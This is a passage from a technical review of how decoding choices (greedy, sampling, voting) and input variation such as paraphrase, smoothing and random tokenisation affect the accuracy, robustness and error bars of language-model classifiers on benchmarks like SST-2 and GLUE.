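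Sampling several answers changes expected accuracy only when the answers are combined into one, as in a vote. If a program instead scores ten samples separately and averages the scores, the average has the same expected value as the score of one sample but is less noisy.

The choice between these scores can determine whether two models differ. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines 100 true-or-false questions on which model A has a 60% chance of being right each time and model B has a 61% chance. Averaging over enough samples shows that B is better, but a majority vote over many samples gives both models 100%. With one sample per question, the standard error of the difference is about seven percentage points, far too large to detect a one-point difference.

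Voting over samples can also hide how much rewording has shifted the model's probabilities, which Joshi and colleagues say a single greedy answer hides. If rewording lowered the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.6 on every text in a two-label task, a single sample would lose a third of its accuracy, while greedy decoding and a vote over a very large number of samples would lose none.

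### A design that separates the factors

A controlled experiment would run five conditions on the same original and altered texts:

| Condition | Answers generated per text | Random choice | How the program combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 1 | no | not at all |
| One sample | 1 | yes | not at all |
| Vote of K samples | K | yes | majority |
| Summed label probabilities | 0 (scores a few short strings) | no | sum for each label |
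| Greedy answers to K versions of the text | K | no | majority |

Comparing one sampled answer with one greedy answer isolates the effect of random choice. Comparing a vote of K samples with a single sample shows the benefit of combining answers, and repeating this with several values of K shows how that benefit grows. If summed label probabilities reproduce the vote's advantage, the advantage does not require random draws. If summed probabilities match the greedy result but a small vote does not, the gap is probably due to sampling noise and should shrink with a larger K.

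The last condition gives greedy decoding as many answers as the vote. Repeating one greedy answer K times would add nothing, so the classifier must answer for the text itself and K − 1 rewordings of it. A fair test at equal computation must count the computation used to write the rewordings. The rewordings must also be made from the text the classifier receives. If that text is an altered sentence, adding the original sentence to the vote would undo the alteration.

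Everything else should stay fixed across conditions: the model version, the instruction, the worked examples, the length limit, the extraction rule and the treatment of unreadable answers. An odd K avoids ties in two-label tasks. Researchers should also report results on paraphrased, perturbed and adversarial texts separately.

The same samples can be used for more than one condition: with K = 9, drawing 45 samples per text gives five separate votes and 45 single answers. Five votes per text also show how much the accuracy of voting varies from run to run, which cannot be measured with only one.

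### Error bars on the same texts

An accuracy of 0.8 on the 872 sentences of the SST-2 development set has a standard error of about 0.014, so Miller's usual 95% interval (1.96 standard errors on either side) runs from roughly 0.77 to 0.83.

Whether this interval is appropriate depends on the claim being made. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A greedy result on the fixed 872 sentences has almost no random error, because a second run gives nearly the same labels. A claim that voting helps with reworded text in general is about the wider population, so it needs the larger interval.

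Comparing two decoders on the same texts can reduce the error considerably. Suppose only the vote is right on 60 of the 872 sentences and only greedy decoding is right on 30, and that greedy accuracy is 0.80. Let $b$ and $c$ stand for these two counts. The difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/N$, about 3.4 points, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}} \approx 0.011$$

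The difference is 3.2 standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence for the vote. Ignoring the pairing and treating the two accuracies as coming from different sentences would raise the standard error to 0.018, and the difference would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for such paired comparisons, including McNemar's test, which uses only the counts $b$ and $c$.

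According to Wang, the standard error of the accuracy difference between two different models, tested on the same questions, is usually about as large as the standard error of a single model's accuracy. Two decoders for one model should agree more often than two different models do, which makes the error smaller. If exactly one of the two decoders is right on 10% of the texts, Miller's sample-size formula gives about 870 texts for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, almost exactly the size of the SST-2 set.

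Several paraphrases of one sentence are not independent observations. With three paraphrases each, the 872 sentences produce 2,616 answers, and the formula for independent answers gives a standard error of 0.008 for an accuracy of 0.8. If the correctness of paraphrases of the same sentence has a correlation of 0.6, the true standard error is about 0.012. Miller found larger effects in real tests with related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

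The usual remedy is to treat each sentence and all its versions as one unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for this reason. It also cites Messing (2026), who found that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

### An interval for the ratio

The robustness ratio needs its own interval, because both its numerator and its denominator contain error. With $C$ for clean accuracy and $P$ for altered accuracy again, a standard approximation is

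$$\frac{\text{SE}(R)}{R} \approx \sqrt{\left(\frac{\text{SE}(P)}{P}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\text{SE}(C)}{C}\right)^2 - \frac{2\,\text{Cov}(P, C)}{P\,C}}$$

The covariance term accounts for the model being more likely to label a reworded sentence correctly when it got the original right. For example, if there are 872 sentences with one reworded version each, accuracy is 0.90 on the originals and 0.75 on the reworded versions, and the model labels both versions correctly for 73% of sentences, then the ratio is 0.83 with a standard error of about 0.015.

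If voting has a similar error and the two errors are independent, the decoding gap has a standard error of 0.021 and a 95% interval of about ±0.04. Using the same texts for both decoding methods should narrow the interval. With 200 sentences, the interval would be about ±0.09, as large as many of the gaps reported for GLUE.

A bootstrap avoids the approximation. The program draws 872 sentences at random from the original 872, allowing repeats, and keeps all versions of each drawn sentence and both decoders' labels for them. It then computes both ratios and the gap between them. It repeats the whole process, including the draw, several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average but accepts it for complicated quantities, and a difference between two ratios is a complicated quantity.

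*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual normal approximation for test sets with fewer than a few hundred items. In its simulations of paired comparisons, the intervals from all the non-Bayesian methods contained the true difference too rarely when there were few items. It recommends a Bayesian method that takes the pairing into account.

Even if decoding made no difference, 68 separate tests at the 5% level would produce about three significant results on average. Holm's correction for multiple tests, which Chandrahas includes, requires the smallest of the 68 p-values to be below about 0.0007. With a standard error of 0.021, a gap must be about 0.07 to meet that threshold. When Chandrahas applied the correction to a published ranking of nine models on more than 14,000 questions, three of the eight differences between adjacent models were not significant.

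### Lowering the temperature to reduce noise

Researchers often lower the temperature to make results more stable. Miller advises against this because it can turn variation among repeated answers to the same question into variation between questions, which sampling more answers per question can't reduce.

In the example where the probability of the correct label ranges evenly from 0 to 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 at temperature 1, and sampling a single answer per question adds another 1/6. At temperature 0, every question scores either 0 or 1, and the variance between questions is 1/4. The total variance with one answer per question is therefore 1/4 at both temperatures, but averaging many samples per question reduces it only at temperature 1, by up to two thirds. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, are consistent with this, since the total noise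 was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 although its sources differed.

Lowering the temperature can also change the score. In the example where the probability ranges from 1/3 to 1, doing so raises expected accuracy from 2/3 to 3/4. For tasks without written reasoning, Miller recommends using the probability of the correct token as the score for each question. On GLUE with one-token labels, this would give the expected accuracy of a single sample without the need to draw samples.

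Miller makes an exception for studies that aim to examine the model at the new temperature. A comparison of decoders is such a study, so a greedy condition belongs in it. But the greedy results describe greedy decoding, and are not a less noisy estimate of the model's performance under sampling.

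## Varying the input compared with sampling the output

Sampling adds randomness after the model has processed the text. Rewording the text, hiding some of its words or splitting the text into different tokens changes the model's input, and so can change which label gets the highest probability.

### Sampling as noise on the logits

A decoder can sample a token by adding a random number to each finished logit and taking the largest sum. For each token $i$ it draws a number $U_i$ evenly between 0 and 1, computes the Gumbel noise $g_i = -\ln(-\ln U_i)$, and picks

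$$\arg\max_i \; (u_i + T g_i)$$

This procedure gives every token exactly its softmax probability. The quantity $-\ln U_i$ is an exponential waiting time with a mean of 1. The token with the largest $u_i/T + g_i$ is also the one with the smallest $-\ln U_i / e^{u_i/T}$, which is a waiting time with rate $e^{u_i/T}$. In a race between independent exponential waiting times, each finishes first with a probability equal to its rate divided by the sum of the rates:

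$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

Top-p sampling removes some tokens before the race starts, and at temperature 0 the noise disappears.

In the film review from the first section, "positive" had a logit of 2.30 and "negative" had one of 1.79. At a temperature of 0.7, sampling returns "negative" when its noise exceeds the noise for "positive" by more than 0.51/0.7 = 0.73. If no other tokens compete, this happens in about a third of draws. The noise has the same distribution for every review, and when labels are one token long, a vote over enough draws averages it out and returns the greedy label.

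In a longer answer, sampling adds randomness at every token, so an early word chosen by chance can change the label. Sampling does not change the wording of the review in the prompt.

### Five wordings of one review

Suppose a positive review has five possible wordings, and the model gives "positive" a different probability for each. The last column uses a temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.9, and a coin flip settles ties.

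| Wording | Probability of "positive" | Greedy label | Vote of ten samples returns "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | positive | 100% |
| 2 | 0.80 | positive | 99.8% |
| 3 | 0.70 | positive | 97% |
| 4 | 0.45 | negative | 33% |
| 5 | 0.40 | negative | 19% |

A user who submits the fourth wording gets "negative" both from greedy decoding and from a vote over a very large number of samples. Drawing more samples can't help, because they all come from the same wording.

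If a program instead rewrites the submitted text into the other four wordings and takes the greedy label for each of the five, "positive" wins three votes to two. Taking one random sample per wording, at temperature 1 without top-p, would give the correct majority only 79% of the time. The benefit here comes from varying the wording, and random decoding reduces it.

The program could also average the probabilities, which gives 0.65 for "positive". The two methods can give different labels. If the probabilities for "positive" are 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.10 and 0.10, the count gives "positive", but the average is 0.37, which gives "negative".

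Like a vote over samples, a vote over wordings works only if most of the answers are right. If the rewriter draws its versions independently and the model labels only 40% of them correctly, a majority vote over five is right 32% of the time. Even if the model labels the user's original wording correctly, the vote could then replace that label with a wrong one.

The rewriter also has to preserve the meaning. For example, it may mistake the adversarial review "Nobody would call the film quick, yet not one minute spent waiting for its last hour is wasted" for a complaint and produce four plain complaints. The classifier would then correctly label all four rewrites "negative", even though the original review is positive. Using the same model to rewrite and to classify makes such shared errors more likely.

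Ideally, the rewriter would produce the same five wordings whichever one the user submitted, and every submission would get the same label. Real rewriters tend to stay close to the text they receive, so a misleading phrase may survive in most of the wordings.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds a guarantee to this kind of vote: no change of up to a stated number of words can alter the label. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, describe a version for language models. The basic method has four steps:

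1. Hide a random selection of the words, either leaving masks in their place or filling the gaps with substitutes.
2. Classify the result, and repeat with many other random selections.
3. Take the most common label, or abstain if the top two labels are too close.
4. From the share of votes for the winning label, calculate how many changed words the result can withstand.

The guarantee relies on hiding the changed words. Suppose a text has $n$ words, the method keeps $s$ of them visible, and an attacker has changed $d$. If all the changed words are hidden, the original and the attacked text look identical to the classifier and get the same label. The probability that at least one changed word stays visible is

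$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}$$

so the attack can shift the probability of any label by at most $\Delta$. With two labels, the winner is safe if its share of the votes exceeds $0.5 + \Delta$. The review "The film is slow, but its last hour is worth the wait" has twelve words, which gives these requirements:

| Words left visible | Share needed for one changed word | Two changed words | Three changed words |
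|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | impossible | impossible |
| 3 | 75% | 95% | impossible |
| 2 | 67% | 82% | 95% |

Hiding more words makes the guarantee easier to reach but gives the classifier less text to base its label on. If only "slow" and "wait" are visible, for example, the most likely label is "negative".

The true share is unknown, so the method uses the lower limit of a confidence interval. If 900 of 1,000 versions get the label "positive", the lower limit is about 0.88. With three visible words, this guarantees that the label stays the same if one word is changed, but not if two are. The guaranteed label can still be wrong, and the guarantee covers only replacements of single words, whereas a paraphrase can change almost every word.

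Smoothing began with image classifiers in 2019. SAFER (2020) replaced words with random synonyms. RanMASK (2021) left masks in the text, which made it hard to read, and SelfDenoise (2024) had a language model fill them in. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes methods that delete random tokens to protect against text an attacker inserts or adds at the end. *AdaptDel* (2025) proposes an adaptable deletion rate.

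Wang, Jin and colleagues first have a language model pick out the most informative words. They then make 1,000 altered versions of each text with synonyms, and keep only the largest cluster of versions with similar meanings. With ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier, the average number of word changes covered by the guarantee was:

| Method | SST-2 | AG News (news topics) |
|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 |
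| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 |

Even these modest figures may be too high for CluCERT, because its proof does not seem to cover the method that produced them. The proof assumes that the filled-in sentence depends only on the visible words and their positions. But the method takes its substitutes mainly from WordNet, a database of synonyms, where it has to look up the hidden word. If an attacker has changed "slow" to "dull", the program looks up "dull", so the filled-in sentence can differ from the one produced without the attack, even though the changed word is hidden. An attack could also affect which words the first step keeps.

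Wang, Jin and colleagues also attacked the open model Vicuna on SST-2 with TextBugger, which makes small edits to characters and words. The attack succeeded in 52% of cases against RanMASK, 45% against SelfDenoise and 41% against CluCERT. The comparison does not include undefended Vicuna, so it doesn't show how much smoothing helped. At 1,000 versions per text, the method also needs about a hundred times as many answers as a vote of ten.

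### Repairing a damaged instruction

Another approach is to repair the input before classification. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) tested this on instructions in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, leaving the texts to be classified unchanged. They used three GLUE tasks (SST-2, QNLI and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical), six instructions per task, and two models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Flan-T5 Large.

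Two attack programs searched for the edits that lowered accuracy most. DeepWordBug changes characters, while TextFooler replaces words with others that have similar numerical representations. The results can be bizarre, as when "the given pair of sentences" in one of the paper's instructions became "the made coupling of condemns".

The paper's self-denoising method gives the model the damaged instruction with a few examples of repairs, and the model writes a clean version by greedy decoding. For comparison, Agrawal and colleagues sampled five repairs at temperature 1, classified each text with all five and took a majority vote. The table gives the share of accuracy lost to the damage, which is one minus the robustness ratio for a single perturbed set.

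| Method | Word changes | Character changes |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.4% | 7.7% |
| Vote over five sampled repairs | 13.0% | 3.7% |
| One greedy repair | 13.0% | 1.6% |
| Greedy repair, repeated up to five times | 12.5% | 1.5% |
| Repeated repair by a fine-tuned model | 7.2% | 3.0% |

One greedy repair did as well as the vote on word changes and better on character changes. Averaged over the two attacks, it reduced the loss of accuracy by 42%, compared with 33% for the vote. Both methods averaged 80.0% accuracy on undamaged instructions, so neither benefited from a lower starting point.

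The difference is small, slightly under one correct label per 100 texts, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. It could also reflect the high temperature, which may have produced poor repairs. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that sampling several repairs is worth the extra computation. An operator can repair an instruction once and reuse it for every text, but the vote requires five answers per text.

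Fluent wording alone did not help. A method that replaced important words with the words that made the instruction most predictable increased the average loss by 16%.

Repairing a review is riskier than repairing an instruction. The operator knows what the instruction should say and can check the repair, but a strange word in a review may be what the reviewer meant to write.

### Training on random tokenisation

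The input can also vary while the text stays the same. A tokeniser normally splits a given text in one fixed way, but its vocabulary usually allows others. "Revolution" might be one token or the four tokens "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on random splits makes models less sensitive to them.

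Their main test was a set of multiple-choice questions about the letters inside words. They fine-tuned a Llama model with about one billion parameters, then compared its accuracy on the usual splits with its accuracy on random ones. The middle rows of the table use StochasTok, an existing method that repeatedly breaks a random token in two. Uniform-K, their own method, makes every split with a given number of breaks equally likely.

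| Splits in fine-tuning | Accuracy on usual splits | Change on random splits |
|---|---|---|
| Usual only | 94.0% | −29.8 points |
| StochasTok, one break per ten tokens | 94.8% | −11.7 points |
| StochasTok, one break per two tokens | 94.8% | −0.5 points |
| Uniform-K, one break per two tokens | 96.2% | −0.6 points |

Training on enough random splits removed almost all of the accuracy loss without lowering accuracy on ordinary text. It also helped against deliberate attacks. When a program searched for the most harmful split, the conventionally trained model's accuracy fell from 94% to 6.1%, while a model trained with Uniform-K scored 69.6%.

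Steger and colleagues also trained a 50-million-parameter model from scratch. Random splits in pre-training alone protected it only mildly, while adding them in fine-tuning protected it much more. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they left the weights unchanged and randomly split the ten worked examples in the prompt. On the letter questions, this reduced the loss caused by heavy splitting from 11.5 points to 5.7. Gains on general multiple-choice tests were small.

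All this randomness comes before the model answers. The model scores each answer option by its probability, so the improvement doesn't depend on sampling answers or taking a vote, and the fine-tuned model needs no extra compute to run.

Questions about letters are a favourable test for this training, because splitting a word exposes its letters. The results don't show that the training would also keep a sentiment label stable under paraphrase, which changes the words themselves.

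### Random classifiers against an attacker

Game theory offers a different argument for randomness. Even an attacker who knows everything else about a classifier must choose a wording without knowing its next random draw. A wording that fools the classifier on one draw may fail on another.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) argued in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that a randomized classifier can outperform any deterministic one. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, their method kept 55% accuracy under a strong attack, compared with 42% for training on attacked images. However, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) later reported in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that existing methods of choosing at random among several models were more vulnerable than first claimed.

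*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) works out when randomness helps. Suppose two classifiers both label a review correctly. One rewording fools the first, another fools the second, and none fools both. An attacker can always fool either classifier used alone. If the operator picks one by coin flip after the attacker has chosen a wording, the label is right half the time.

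The paper calls the size of this advantage the matching penny gap, after a game in which a player wins by being unpredictable. It equals the probability of picking a classifier that some rewording can fool, minus the highest probability of picking one that the same single rewording fools. In the example, the gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For any random mixture of classifiers,

$$\text{error of the mixture} = \text{average error of its members} - \text{average gap}$$

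where every error is measured under attack.

In a two-label task, sampling a one-token label gives no protection through unpredictability. Once the Gumbel noise is fixed, the decoder outputs "positive" whenever the logit of "positive" exceeds that of "negative" by more than some threshold. Each draw sets a new threshold, but for a positive review, the wording with the lowest probability of "positive" is the best attack against all of them.

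A single sample can still beat greedy decoding under attack. Suppose an attacker can push the probability of "positive" down to 0.4 on a positive review and up to 0.3 on a negative one:

| Rule | Accuracy on the positive review | Accuracy on the negative review | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| One sample at temperature 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| "Positive" if its probability exceeds 0.35 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

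A fixed threshold of 0.35 beats both greedy decoding and sampling. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that with two labels, some fixed threshold always does at least as well as the random classifier. The random classifier's error is at least the average error over all thresholds, and the best threshold can't be worse than that average. But the best threshold need not be 0.5, the one greedy decoding uses, so the theorem does not show that greedy decoding is better than sampling. To find the best threshold, an operator needs the model's probabilities and a set of attacked texts with known labels.

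The theorem also applies to random changes of the input. If a program rewrites each text once at random and reports the label, some threshold on the share of "positive" labels across all possible rewrites does at least as well. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a practical way to remove the randomness, which is to draw the random changes once, store them, and take a majority vote over the same set for every text. This produces a deterministic classifier that keeps the performance of the random one.

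With three or more labels, the best rule may have to be random. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues credit the first example of this to García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) construct several more in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*.

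For example, suppose an entailment task has one hypothesis for each of its three labels, and an attacker can turn any two of them into the same ambiguous sentence. This gives three ambiguous sentences, one for each pair of labels. A fixed rule can protect the entailed hypothesis by answering "entailment" to both sentences it can become, but the attacker can then cause errors on the other two hypotheses. No fixed rule gets more than one of the three right under this attack, while a coin flip between the two possible labels gets each one right half the time.

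The advantage depends on one sentence having two correct labels, one for each hypothesis it could have come from. This doesn't happen with faithful paraphrases, although it might with careless adversarial rewrites.

This theory does not explain the gains that Joshi and colleagues report for voting on GLUE, because their adversarial texts were fixed in advance and the paper describes no attacker who adapted to either decoder. A vote over many samples would also be nearly as predictable as greedy decoding. Even a single sample protects poorly if the attacker can try again. A classifier that is right 40% of the time on an attacked text has a 99% chance of giving at least one wrong label in five independent attempts.

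## How much labels vary across samples, paraphrases and repeated runs

A label can change because the decoder drew different tokens, because someone reworded the input, or because the server rounded its sums differently at temperature 0. In the only study here that compares the first two, rewording the instruction changed more labels than sampling at a low temperature. Rounding probably changes the fewest, at least when the answer is a single word.

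### Four instructions, three runs each

Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, tested eight open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on the same 4,000 news articles (1,000 from each of four categories). They wrote a basic instruction and three paraphrases of it, and ran each version three times at a temperature of 0.2 and a top-p of 0.9 to separate the effect of wording from that of sampling. They reworded only the instruction, so the study does not measure sensitivity to changes in the articles' wording.

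The instruction specifies a reply in JSON, a machine-readable format, with exactly three fields: the category, a quotation of five to ten words that supports it, and three short phrases copied from the article.

| Model | Replies with JSON, basic instruction | Replies with JSON, worst paraphrase | Same label for basic instruction and paraphrase | Same label in all three basic runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
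| Llama 3 8B | 94.7% | 14.8% | 83–94% | 87.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.1% | 96.0% | 91–93% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.6% | 30.9% | 94–95% | 97.7% |
| Falcon3 7B | 96.8% | 95.1% | 95–96% | 93.8% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 98.4% | 98.5% | 90–96% | 97.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 38.2% | 14.1% | 20–35% | 34.0% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 97.3% | 84.7% | 91–95% | 95.8% |
| LFM2 8B | 97.4% | 96.1% | 93–94% | 94.7% |

For seven of the models, the labels were mostly stable, but the format often wasn't. Qwen2.5 met all the format requirements in 58% of its replies to one paraphrase and 0.7% to another. Its labels could still be recovered because Maiti and Chowdhury also looked for a category name in replies with broken JSON. The Qwen reply they print has the right label, but a strict parser would have rejected it because the brackets around the list of phrases are missing.

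Olmo is the exception, since its agreement with one paraphrase was only 20%, below the 25% expected from two random guesses among four categories. Many of its replies probably contained no readable category, so the low figure doesn't show that the model often assigned different categories to the same articles.

The last two columns of the table are not directly comparable. The run-to-run figure requires three matching labels instead of two, and it is always slightly below the share of articles with JSON in all three runs. This suggests that it counts missing JSON as a changed label, while the paraphrase figure does not. If so, dividing the run-to-run figure by that share removes most of the problem, and the label differed between runs on only 0.7–2.6% of articles with JSON in every run. When three runs split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so two runs disagreed on average on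 about 0.5–1.7% of these articles. By comparison, a paraphrase changed or removed the label on 4–17% of articles for the seven stable models.

The low temperature explains part of this difference. With two labels, a temperature of 0.2 and a top-p of 0.9, sampling always returns the same label once that label's raw probability reaches about 0.61. At the temperature of 0.7 that Joshi and colleagues give for GLUE, the threshold rises to 0.82, so more labels would change between runs. The category is also the first field of the reply, so little random text comes before it.

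The paper's third measure, agreement in following the whole format, is harder to use. The definition requires both replies to be valid, but Mistral scores about 70% even though only 43% of its replies were valid, so the measure must also count pairs in which both replies break the format. Olmo looks very stable across runs, at 94.5%, mainly because it nearly always failed to follow the format.

### Replies that leave the requested format

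Even at temperature 0, rewording a prompt can turn a one-word answer into a paragraph. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, tested five compact models on 150 questions with five rewordings each. When the original prompt asked for a bare label or a single choice, only about 22% of the replies to reworded prompts contained the correct label. Liu and Meng say the other 78% were entirely outside the set of allowed answers.

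These two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for replies that are valid labels but wrong, such as "negative" for a positive review. Either the models never made this kind of mistake, which is hard to believe, or the 78% includes some of these mistakes. Some of the rewordings may also have weakened the request for a bare label, in which case a reply in prose would be reasonable.

Even so, the result makes unreadable answers a more plausible cause of a decoding gap, at least for small models. Suppose a rewording leaves only a 20% chance that a sampled reply contains a readable label. Greedy decoding may then produce prose every time, but ten samples will include at least one readable label 89% of the time. A vote that ignores unreadable replies would then have a large advantage, even if the rewording had not changed which label the model rates as more probable. Joshi and colleagues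 reworded the GLUE texts and asked for a restricted format, which should have made prose answers less likely. They don't publish the share of unreadable greedy answers, which would settle the question.

*The Calibration Floor* (2026) found a similar effect when testing whether models improve their answers on a second attempt. The paper separates gains due to better answers from gains due to more readable ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, one prompt change moved the gain from readability from 10.5 points to −1.0. The new instruction was longer, and the models ran out of space before they reached the marker for the final answer. When the researchers extracted the answers again with a grammar that allowed only valid ones, no unreadable answers remained in any of the 14 combinations they tested.

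### Greedy decoding against the average sample

Song and colleagues compared greedy decoding with sampling without a vote. For each item, they scored one greedy answer and averaged the scores of 16 to 128 answers sampled at temperature 1 without top-p. They ran seven models on six of the tests, and three of those models on WildBench as well. The averages below come from the paper's scores. A positive number means greedy decoding did better.

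| Test | Task | Samples per item | Average greedy lead (points) | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | fairly simple open requests | 16 | −0.4 | −2.4 to 2.4 |
| MixEval | questions with short answers | 16 | 0.7 | −0.2 to 2.1 |
| MMLU-Redux | multiple choice | 32 | 0.9 | −2.9 to 2.7 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 128 | 3.8 | 0.7 to 11.5 |
| Arena-Hard | difficult technical requests | 16 | 3.9 | −0.1 to 7.6 |
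| WildBench | difficult requests from real users | 16 | 4.6 | 1.5 to 8.9 |
| HumanEval | programming | 128 | 15.8 | 5.5 to 26.7 |

Greedy decoding outscores sampling by less than a point on the two tests most like classification, and by far more on programming, where one bad token can break the answer. Scores on those two tests also vary least between runs. Across 32 runs on MMLU-Redux, no model's best and worst scores differed by more than 2.8 points, while on HumanEval, a programming test, the difference reached 27.5. Song and colleagues attribute this stability to the small number of possible answers. They found no link between a model's size and how much its score varied, but further training on human preferences often reduced the variation.

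On AlpacaEval, sampling did better for six of the seven models. The other notable exception is Llama 3 8B on MMLU-Redux, where the average sample scored 50.7% and greedy decoding 47.8%. The standard deviation across sampled runs was only 0.7 points, so chance does not explain the difference. Llama 3 8B also has the largest decoding gap in the GLUE comparison. On MMLU-Redux the models wrote out their reasoning and answered in a sentence, so both hidden majorities and unreadable greedy answers are possible. The paper's greedy score for Qwen2 7B on this test is uncertain, because the main table gives 64.4% and a later table gives 61.0%, which would put sampling slightly ahead.

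Song and colleagues also say that their own tests with Llama 3 8B gave results consistent with those of Renze and Guven (2024), who found that temperatures between 0 and 1 made no statistically significant difference on multiple-choice questions.

### Choosing the best of several samples

A single sample usually does worse than greedy decoding, but a set of samples often contains a better answer. Song and colleagues therefore used two reward models, which score answer quality, to pick the best of Llama 3 8B's samples. They also calculated the score of an "oracle" that always picks the best sample.

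| Method (score in %) | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU-Redux | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, greedy | 26.8 | 47.8 | 67.6 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, average sample | 29.2 | 50.7 | 64.4 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, picked by a reward model | 30.0–31.2 | 63.1–63.9 | 84.2–85.7 | 60.4–62.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, picked by the oracle | 41.2 | 90.3 | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, average sample | 50.1 | 82.4 | 83.8 | 84.1 |

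With a real reward model, the small model overtakes GPT-4-Turbo only on GSM8K. With the oracle, it does so on three tests, but the oracle needs the correct answers, and its score is almost meaningless for classification because random guesses can easily include the right label. On a question with four options, 32 random guesses include the right one 99.99% of the time, and ten are enough to include the right label for a positive or negative review 99.9% of the time.

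These results don't conflict with gains from voting, which the paper did not test. Average accuracy across samples measures how often one draw is right, while a vote depends on which answer is most common. In the paper's example, a school mathematics problem about how many of ten karate classes a boy can miss, Qwen2 7B's greedy answer is the correct number, 4, although 89% of its 128 samples are wrong. (The greedy answer is right by luck, since it subtracts a price of six dollars from ten classes.) The four samples printed in the paper give 10, 1, 16 and 9. If the other wrong answers were as scattered, the correct one could win a vote with 11% of the samples. In a two-label task, all the wrong answers fall on the same label, so an error rate of 89% would lose the vote almost every time. Gains from voting on mathematics are therefore a poor guide to its effect on classifying sentiment or question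 pairs.

### Varying temperature and wording together

A researcher would have to test multiple wordings at multiple temperatures to learn whether sampling makes labels more or less sensitive to rewording. Several studies have used designs close to this.

*Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) used 25 temperatures from 0.1 to 5.0 for the model that paraphrased the instruction, with ten versions at each, but kept the classifier at 0.1. *Beyond Labels* (2024) varied temperature and prompt wording for fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, but only one at a time. The lowest of five temperatures between 0.1 and 1.9 gave the best accuracy, and the same prompt out of five was best for both models. Maiti and Chowdhury combined different wordings with repeated runs, but at a single temperature.

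Other studies hold the decoder fixed and change only the wording of the prompt. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a language model judged whether 1,000 work tasks were exposed to automation. Three rewordings of the instruction left 84.3%, 87.0% and 88.7% of the yes-or-no labels unchanged. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models 200 opinion questions at temperature 0, with five paraphrases of each question. The most consistent model gave its usual answer to about 91% of the paraphrases.

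In Alhetelah and Ahmad's study, chance-corrected agreement between original and paraphrase ranged from 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.67 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where 1 is perfect. The correction matters for a model that outputs "Yes" for nearly everything. If its labels match 90% of the time and chance alone would produce 85%, the corrected score is only (0.90 − 0.85)/(1 − 0.85) = 0.33. Alhetelah and Ahmad used a single decoding setting, which they name as a limitation, so their results can't show whether sampling would have helped.

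Temperature 0 is a common choice in such studies. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) adopts it so that sampling noise doesn't mix with the effect of wording. This does remove the noise, but it can also make the effect of wording look larger. If wording $j$ gives "positive" with probability $a_j$, and $\bar a$ is the average over $J$ wordings, the variance of one sampled label from a randomly chosen wording has two parts:

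$$\bar a(1-\bar a) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} a_j(1-a_j) + \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(a_j - \bar a)^2$$

The first part comes from the random draws and the second from the wording. For the five wordings of one review in the previous section, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.45 and 0.40, the parts are:

| Decoder | Variance from draws | Variance from wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, temperature 1 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
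| Greedy | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

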